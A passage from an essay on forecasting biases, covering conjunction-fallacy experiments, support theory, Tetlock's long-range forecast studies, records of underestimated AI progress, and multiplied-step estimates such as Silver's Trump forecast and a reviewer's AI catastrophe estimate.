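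The difference was smaller for oil, perhaps because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of a price rise without being told. In a problem about a man under police investigation, 23% of students thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. When the statement added a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the figure was 50%. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely and does not come to mind at once.

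Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than to judge how likely both are to happen. A Soviet invasion of Poland would have made a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations quite likely, and this may have raised the forecasters' estimates of the chance that both would happen.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. They also warned that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, people can more easily tell the story of a careful plan succeeding than think of all the small accidents that could ruin it. This can make them too confident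 that a safety plan will work.

### Objections to the conjunction experiments

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have been reminded of a real danger that the others overlooked. If so, the longer version could have produced the better estimate, and the other group's 0.14% was too low. The averages show that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth.

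This objection does not apply when the same person sees both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second, although it cannot be more probable. When the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the longer statement attractive.

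The best-known problem of this kind describes a woman called Linda, whose personality suits a feminist better than a bank teller. People often rank "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". When Tversky and Kahneman said only that Linda was 31, almost everyone ranked the two statements correctly.

Some participants may have misunderstood the question. Someone who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" could take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. "Probable" can also mean something like "believable" in ordinary speech. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a misunderstanding should not count as a fallacy. They used the word only when most people, after an explanation, agree that they made a real error of reasoning and should have known better. They say participants' comments in later discussions met this standard.

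Tversky and Kahneman also asked participants to bet on a sequence of colours appearing in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears every time the longer one does. Most people still chose the longer one, which looked more typical of a mostly green die. Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that participants were simply trying to win $25, so they didn't have to interpret the word "probability". But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students an argument for each sequence, 76% recognised the correct argument.

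Gigerenzer (1991), a leading critic of this research, objected to calling such answers errors of probability. On one view, probability describes how often something happens in a long series of cases, so its rules do not apply to a single event such as a diplomatic break in 1983. He also argued that many of the errors shrink or disappear when the question asks how many people in a group fit each description.

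Tversky and Kahneman also found that some changes of wording reduced the error, but asking for percentages was not enough. When they asked 147 students what percentage of the men surveyed had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Gigerenzer's point still supports counting cases among 1,000 imagined futures, although the resulting numbers may still be inaccurate.

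### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without any added detail. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 students were asked, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did students who imagined Ford winning. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

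In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted, so imagining an outcome does not change every judgement about it.

In a 1977 study described in Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Lee Ross and his colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later, for example, commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. In other research, people who had explained an invented social theory remained more confident in it a week later.

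Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a reason for the effect. To explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and look at how well it fits the evidence, neglecting other outcomes that might fit equally well. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore increase their confidence in it. If Koehler is right, a forecaster who spends months explaining how civilisation could collapse may come to expect collapse without finding any new evidence for it.

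The effect has limits. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) cite research in which repeatedly imagining how a past event could have gone differently made the alternative seem less plausible, whereas research on future events had found that repetition made them seem more plausible.

### Thinking of other causes

If people become too confident by focusing on one explanation, considering other explanations should make them less confident. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, tested this with short stories in which the cause of an event was unclear. In one, a firefighter had died on duty. Participants judged the probability of a particular cause, such as smoke inhalation, and listed their thoughts as they did so. Those who had considered several causes gave the stated cause a lower probability.

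That result alone does not show that thinking of other causes lowered the estimate, because people who already doubted the stated cause may have looked harder for alternatives. In a second experiment, Dougherty and colleagues varied how likely the participants' scenarios were, which also affected the judged probability of the main scenario. They concluded that people "prune" their scenarios by checking them for consistency and looking for the most plausible ones. People may therefore discard a weak alternative before it affects their estimate.

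*The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) describes murder-mystery experiments in which people learned about one suspect and later about others. Learning about new suspects did not reliably reduce belief in the first suspect's guilt. In a different study, people who saw several equally coherent explanations at once divided the probability almost evenly, giving each about 33% when there were three and 20% when there were five. Niedermeier suggests that an explanation presented first, or as the main one, becomes the default.

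*Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) explains how people can judge one possibility without comparing it with its rivals. Someone asked who will win the American basketball championship might think of the Chicago Bulls, decide that they have the qualities of a champion and stop there, even though another team may have the same qualities or better ones. This method often works for people with good standards, such as an experienced fan who knows what champions are like. But nobody has watched enough civilisations collapse to know which warning signs come only before a collapse and which also come before a recovery.

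*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports one study with medical professionals and two with undergraduates. People neglected other causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. This neglect can make an estimate too low. For example, someone estimating the chance of famine after a wheat epidemic may forget that a drought could cause famine that same year, even if the epidemic is mild.

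A forecaster could therefore assume the famine has happened and ask what might have caused it. This should bring more routes to mind, but Koehler's account implies that the assumption will also make the famine seem more likely. The forecaster should then do the same with a good harvest.

### Explaining an alternative

Hirt and Markman tested a remedy of this kind on 115 baseball fans in 1993. The fans read about the seven teams in one division. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might have finished first, while others explained an Expos victory and then a victory by a different team. Finally, all the fans estimated the probability that the Expos would win the division.

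| What the fans explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos win | 68.6% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45.3% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51.4% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45.1% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64.5% |

People who explained how the Expos baseball team might win judged that outcome almost 23 percentage points more likely. Having them also explain how another plausible team might win removed most or all of that increase. Explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, did little to reduce it. A forecaster who compares a detailed catastrophe with one absurdly optimistic future may therefore be no less confident that the catastrophe will happen.

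The alternative can also be a different version of the same outcome. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, people explained a win by one of two school football teams. Their predictions favoured that team, but the bias disappeared if they also explained a wider or narrower win by the same team, even though they still remembered more facts in its favour. Hirt and Markman argue that the second explanation made people realise how uncertain the match was, so they began to consider other results themselves.

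The remedy returned people to the judgement they would have made without explaining anything, which could still be wrong. A third experiment asked whether people who take risks make better firefighters. The evidence described one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had made two risky choices and two cautious ones, so it showed no relationship. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect positive one, people who explained why risk-takers might succeed gave an average estimate of 0.65. Those who explained two different possibilities gave averages between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 from people who had explained nothing but still above the 0 that the evidence supported.

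The baseball estimates may have had a similar problem. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 45.9% chance but, on average, ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. If they had also given the Phillies 45.9%, only about 8% would have remained for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible winners. Hirt and Markman did not ask for a probability for every team, but when people do give separate probabilities to many alternatives, the total often exceeds 100%.

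### Splitting an event into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. On this theory, people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

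P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and for B. Under the theory, support also usually rises when someone replaces a general description with a list of its parts. For example, if "famine" has a support of 2 and "no famine" has a support of 8, the judged probability of famine is 2/10, or 20%. "Famine caused by rust, drought, war or anything else" describes the same event, but the list may bring more evidence to mind and raise the support to 3. The judged probability is then 3/11, or about 27%.

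The same rule explains totals above 100%. Suppose four outcomes cover every possibility, and each has a support of 1 when named. A person judging one of them compares it with "anything else". The other three would have a combined support of 3 if they were named, but they have only 2 under that vague label. The person therefore gives the named outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. Judging all four outcomes this way gives a total of about 133%.

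In a 1978 experiment that Niedermeier describes, Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues gave people lists of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out some of the reasons, people gave higher probabilities to those that remained. The missing reasons belonged under "all other problems", which was on the list, but people did not move enough probability to that category. A forecaster who lists six disasters and ends with "things turn out well" may likewise give too little probability to the good futures, because a single vague label covers them all.

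*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) lists other studies in which naming the parts of an event raised the judged probability of the whole, including for deaths from natural events and for the survival of a patient. Karmarkar and Kupor also reproduced the effect in an experiment where participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, then moved a slider without numbers to show how likely infection seemed. The average position was equivalent to 56 out of 100 when the text named one kind of flea, and 61 when it named seven. The increase was small, but it occurred even though both groups had read the 58% figure. However, some earlier research found that naming only a few examples could make the general event seem less likely.

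### Tetlock's experts and the future of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether political experts show the same effect. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins describes an exercise from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. When Tetlock asked experts simply whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%. He then divided the possible futures into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum outcomes, economic downturns and the level of hostility between the two sides. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios added up to 158% on average.

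Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to see the case for opposing outcomes. Foxes had been the better forecasters, but the scenarios affected them most, and their probabilities added up to 209%. Their open-mindedness may explain this, since someone who can see how many different scenarios might come true is likely to give each of them some probability.

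Even after the experts adjusted their figures to total 100%, the foxes tended not to return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy had fallen to the level of the hedgehogs. In an invented example, an expert gives a break-up of Canada a 20% chance and a united Canada 80%. The expert then gives four stories of break-up 15% each and two stories of unity 45% each, for a total of 150%. Reducing every figure in proportion brings the total back to 100%, but the break-up stories now make up 40% of it. This is double the expert's original estimate for a break-up, because more stories were written about that outcome.

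The expert could avoid this by keeping the original 20% and dividing it among the four stories. If a story revealed a danger the expert had overlooked, they could raise the 20%, but they would have to give that reason. This also makes it harder for a list of disasters to raise the estimate merely by being long.

Collins concludes that scenario exercises may have little value, because they confused the foxes and failed to open the minds of the hedgehogs. Hirt and Markman's results are more encouraging, but their participants explained only one alternative and did not have to assign probabilities to every branch of a large tree. Writing down a few plausible alternatives can weaken a forecaster's attachment to one story, but a forecaster who writes down dozens needs to make sure that their probabilities add up to 100%.

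### When each cause has its own probability

Karmarkar and Kupor's main finding was the opposite effect, that a more detailed description can lower the judged probability. A third group in the flea experiment read the same list of seven fleas with a probability beside each one, such as 8%. The text also stated the total of these probabilities, 58%. This group's average judgement was 48 out of 100, compared with 61 for people who saw the list without the probabilities.

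The effect also appeared when one cause was responsible for nearly all the risk. In another experiment, some participants read that a medicine gave headaches to 70% of people through its effect on a protein. Others read that it gave headaches to 70% of people through one protein and to a further 0.001% through another. The second group read about a very slightly higher risk but judged a headache less likely, rating it 6.9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.5 in the first group. Dividing an 86% chance of an allergic reaction between two types of pollen, at 46% and 40%, also made the reaction seem less likely.

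Karmarkar and Kupor think that small probabilities prompt people to consider why an outcome might not happen, and that people then combine these thoughts more by averaging than by adding. The effect also appeared when the outcome was a benefit, so it was not just wishful thinking about harm. In further experiments, it influenced what information people looked for and what they decided to do.

This resembles the multiple-stage fallacy, except that each of the seven fleas could cause the infection without the others, so their probabilities should be added rather than multiplied. A government that reported a 5% chance of famine from each of six separate causes might worry its citizens less than one that reported a single risk of nearly 30%. Karmarkar and Kupor's participants judged the outcome less likely even though they had seen the correct total, so printing the total beside the list may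 not prevent this.

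## The record of long-range forecasts

Experiments can show that people's probabilities are inconsistent, but to learn whether their forecasts come true, researchers have to collect forecasts with deadlines and wait. Philip Tetlock, who ran the exercise on the future of Canada, has waited as long as 25 years.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting the forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe the forecasters as about 280 anonymous volunteers whose work involved some prediction, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They made some 28,000 predictions.

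On a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

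The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Collins adds that a group of undergraduates did far worse than the experts. He also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that offering only three sensible options makes random guessing look good, because it rules out absurd guesses, such as the economy growing by a million per cent. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the popular summary that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

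The average also masked a difference between the hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, and the foxes. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better and sometimes also beat the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much. Qualifications, politics and access to secret information made no such difference.

Hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to call an event "certain" or "impossible". They also tended to add support for a conclusion with words like "moreover", while foxes often introduced opposing points with "however". The wheat forecast follows the hedgehog style, since each sentence supports the same conclusion. Hedgehogs were worse calibrated than foxes, which suggests that their confident claims failed more often than their wording implied.

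The hedgehogs changed their minds very little when results surprised them. Tetlock used probability theory to calculate how far each unexpected result should have shifted an expert's beliefs. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If a result should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have ended at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident when they should have become less confident.

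Foxes had this problem too. Experts of both kinds nearly always estimated the odds as if their own view of the world were correct.

The hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. Their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. Each hedgehog followed one idea, but the ideas differed, so their most extreme mistakes partly cancelled out. This is a reason for someone who reads many alarming or reassuring forecasts to average them instead of choosing the most persuasive, though averaging works only if the forecasters don't all share the same idea.

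Some hedgehogs who had done badly said that a predicted event had nearly happened, but almost none of them excused a rival for the same reason. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, and the hedgehogs still trailed. Some also argued that their ideas described long-term trends, which a few years could not test. The hedgehogs disagreed about what those trends were, so most of them had to be wrong. But only a longer study could show whether anyone could forecast so far ahead.

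### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had asked a few such questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last forecast period ended in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, each of 21 candidates (nearly all countries) would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from its country or a border would move.

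Few of these changes happened. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, so the answer to five of the 42 nuclear questions was "yes". Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those on Sudan and on Russia and Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares specialists, who had studied or written about the subject, with the other participants, who were also highly educated.

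| Forecasts for 25 years ahead | Average probability given to changes that happened | Average probability given to changes that didn't | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Borders: specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

A forecaster who knew how often changes would happen, but not where, would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. Both groups did better on both subjects. Specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons, perhaps because bomb engineering is better understood than the politics of secession.

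In 1997, one forecaster explained that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. They expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years from having a bomb. Besides identifying the danger, the forecaster considered what would prevent it in most countries, a step missing from single-path reasoning.

Tetlock and colleagues also counted how often forecasters were on the wrong side of 50%. When nuclear specialists rated a change more likely than not, it did not happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other participants. When the specialists rated a change less likely than not, it happened anyway 2% of the time. For borders, the specialists' figures were 24% and 9%. The counts combine all three deadlines and include many judgements of the same few events, so they are weaker evidence than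 hundreds of separate events would be.

Tetlock and colleagues asked about slow changes to give forecasters a fair chance. Forecasters in 1997 would have been certain to fail if asked to name the American president of 2022, and certain to succeed if asked whether Iceland would have nuclear weapons, so the study used subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. The results show that people can predict some things 25 years ahead, but not how many, and they provide little evidence about forecasts of a fast-moving technology. Tetlock and colleagues concede that a sceptic could say they asked easy questions in a quiet period of history.

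The study had other weaknesses. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything close to zero down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero, and there is no way to tell which of those came from forecasters who thought a change had a 3% chance and which from forecasters who thought it almost impossible.

A forecaster can also score well despite reasoning badly about the steps. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it survives. The other swaps the two probabilities. Both arrive at 18% and would receive the same score, although they disagree about both steps. We could tell who understood the country better only from separate forecasts of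 the regime's survival and of the bomb.

Participants also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk stays constant, a 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 63.4% chance over a century, and a 10% chance of a border change in five years becomes about 41% over 25 years. Most participants who gave a change at least a 10% chance in five years chose lower figures for the longer periods than a constant risk implies. They may have expected the risk to fall, or they may have stayed too close to their first answer. Someone who stays too close to a small annual figure will underestimate the danger over the long run.

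### Forecasts that expected too little

Experts often miss large changes. Halfway through 2011, Gardner and Tetlock looked back at *The Economist*'s preview of that year. It did not mention the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, or the killing of Osama bin Laden, and they knew of no other forecaster who had predicted even one of the three. Intelligence analysts had long known that Tunisia and Egypt could become unstable, but they could not foresee that one Tunisian fruit seller's protest would set off the uprisings.

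Recent forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) provide a more systematic record of excessive caution. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results.

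| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result shows how badly a near-zero forecast can score when the event happens. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts also gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust the experts' view of AI somewhat more.

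A single surprise doesn't prove that 2.3% was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 times. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of only about 3 in 100,000 that all of them would happen. But the same advances in AI led to all four, so anyone who underestimated those advances would probably have given every result too low a probability. The four results are therefore better evidence of one large misjudgement than of four separate ones.

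In a survey run between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the best accuracy any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, more than four years early.

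A reader's comment on the institute's post makes the miss look smaller. The section had only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect predicted about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. No earlier model had solved more than one, but four models together had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI could solve. The problems also change over time, and the question counts the best result on any set, so one unusually easy set could decide the outcome. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much more, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

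Forecasts for 2026 have also looked low. In a survey that opened in April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

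Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and reached a similar conclusion. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he also underestimated it.

Not every forecast of AI erred in this direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on company revenue and too high on public attention. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

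### Errors in both directions

The same people can expect too much change in one field and too little in another. Participants in the 25-year study overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of 6 percentage points at the longest deadline and underestimated border changes by 3 points. The institute's 2022 panel expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

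Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

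This record gives a forecaster good reason to distrust a 95% probability of catastrophe that rests on one big idea, but no general reason to replace it with a probability close to zero. "AI will improve slowly, as other technologies have" is also a single line of development, and someone who assumes it without considering faster progress can be just as overconfident. A forecaster can correct for both mistakes by looking at results for similar questions, since the error on carbon capture is a poor guide to the error on AI.

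### What no record can show

These methods depend on events that sometimes happen and leave people alive to count them. When Tetlock asked his 1997 participants about nuclear war, no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. On average, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other participants put it at 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened, they would have scored worse with the same reasoning.

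Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years. The absence of nuclear war is some evidence that the risk was lower, but it doesn't rule out 5%.

Human extinction is even harder to forecast because it has no past cases. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 1% risk of extinction every year, and another 1,000 each faced a 0.01% risk, about 366 of the first group and 990 of the second would remain after a century. All the survivors would have the same record of 100 years without extinction, whichever risk they had faced. A forecaster who always put the chance of extinction at zero would have a perfect score in every surviving civilisation.

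For great disasters that leave survivors, Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score as a partial remedy. The Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave a disaster 1% before it happened only a little more than one who gave it 10% (0.98 against 0.81). A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes the first forecaster twice as heavily as the second (4.6 against 2.3). This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but there is still nothing to score until one occurs.

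Most of the evidence for forecasting skill covers short periods, so skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to forecasts about extinction. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at distinguishing events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. That advantage is impressive, but it applies to forecasts made less than a year ahead.

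Forecasters who succeed over 25 years may not succeed over 50. Extrapolating from their results, Tetlock and colleagues estimated that forecasts of border changes would be no better than always saying 50% after about 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100. The projection rests on only three deadlines and assumes that accuracy keeps declining in the same way. The specialists' advantage also doesn't help us choose between forecasts of nuclear war over these longer periods, because specialists and non-specialists both put the chance at around 30% over 50 years and 40% over 100.

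The institute's 2022 tournament made it possible to compare forecasters' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The answers to more of the questions will be known in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

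## Estimates made by multiplying steps

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so readers have to judge it by the reasoning behind the number. Some forecasters make that easier by giving a probability for every step toward disaster and multiplying them together. This stops them from treating a best guess as settled, because each uncertain step lowers the result. The method can also produce a number far too low, as it did in a well-known forecast about an American election.

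### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

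He had political reasons for his doubts. In the extract printed in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he argued that even if Trump reached the end, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to stop him. Trump was unpopular with independent voters and had once supported abortion rights and universal health care.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Yudkowsky points out in *Multiple stage fallacy* that prediction markets then gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would give only 25%. Silver's account, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump has to win on first ballot* (2016), put Trump's chance on the betting site Betfair at about 70% that week and 56% on 1 April. For a 70% chance overall, Trump would have needed about an 84% chance at each of the last two stages. He won the nomination, and Business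 Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as saying "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

One surprise does not show that a 2% forecast was bad. The 25% estimate for the fifth stage is a stronger reason to doubt it. Under the chain rule, that figure should be the chance of surviving the fifth stage *given* that Trump had survived the first four, and a candidate who had survived four stages was much stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that people could have recognised Trump as a serious contender between July 2015 and January 2016, but that Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, had committed itself to the six stages.

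### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Yudkowsky attributes estimates like this to three mistakes: forecasters don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when earlier ones are passed, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid assigning high probabilities.

Silver knew about conditional probabilities. But Yudkowsky argues on the reference site Arbital that imagining Trump winning four stages changes a forecaster's beliefs much less than watching him do it. Silver was probably judging how Trump would do the following spring by what he believed about Trump in August.

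Betting odds on Trump's nomination show how an alternative route can matter. A candidate without a majority of delegates could still win at a contested convention, where delegates vote more than once. On 1 April bettors put the chance of such a convention at 63% and Trump's chance of the nomination at 56%. Even if he was certain to win whenever one ballot was enough, that accounted for only 37 of the 56 points. The other 19 had to come from contested conventions, so bettors must have given him at least a 30% chance of winning one. Silver thought the odds made little sense. People can therefore disagree about whether a forecaster has overlooked a real route, and in this case the answer depended on how the delegates would behave.

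Reluctance to give high probabilities distorts estimates made from long lists of steps. Someone who never gives any step more than an 80% chance will give a ten-step event at most an 11% chance and a 20-step event at most about 1%, whatever the event is. The person who writes the list can then get almost any answer by changing the number of steps.

### Is it really a fallacy?

Multiplying correctly conditioned probabilities is simply valid, so a long list is not an error in itself. A philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog relied on this point when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He gave humanity five chances to escape:

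- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI;
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe;
- a 70% chance that better methods make it safe if ordinary training doesn't;
- a 60% chance that near-misses lead people to shut it down;
- a 20% chance that it can't defeat humanity.

The chance that all five escapes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog addressed the multiple-stage fallacy by saying that each figure already assumed the earlier escapes had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on.

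Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that a forecaster can call a number conditional without doing the work to make it so. This matters for the two 70% figures. Suppose making AI safe is either easy, and each method has a 95% chance of working, or hard, and each has a 20% chance. If there is a two-in-three chance that it is easy, ordinary training has a 70% chance of working, as in the review. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that better methods will work falls to 28%. Using 28% instead of the second 70% raises the chance of disaster from 2.6% to 6.2%.

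These numbers are invented, and Bentham's Bulldog could reply that he had already allowed for the bad news, but a reader can't tell from the figure alone whether he did. Harms also thought the list left out some routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of human power through competition with AI. Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk from another route outside the list, the deliberate misuse of AI, separately at 8%. That is three times the risk from his five stages, so multiplying the stages can leave out much of the total risk even when every step is right.

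### Carlsmith's six premises

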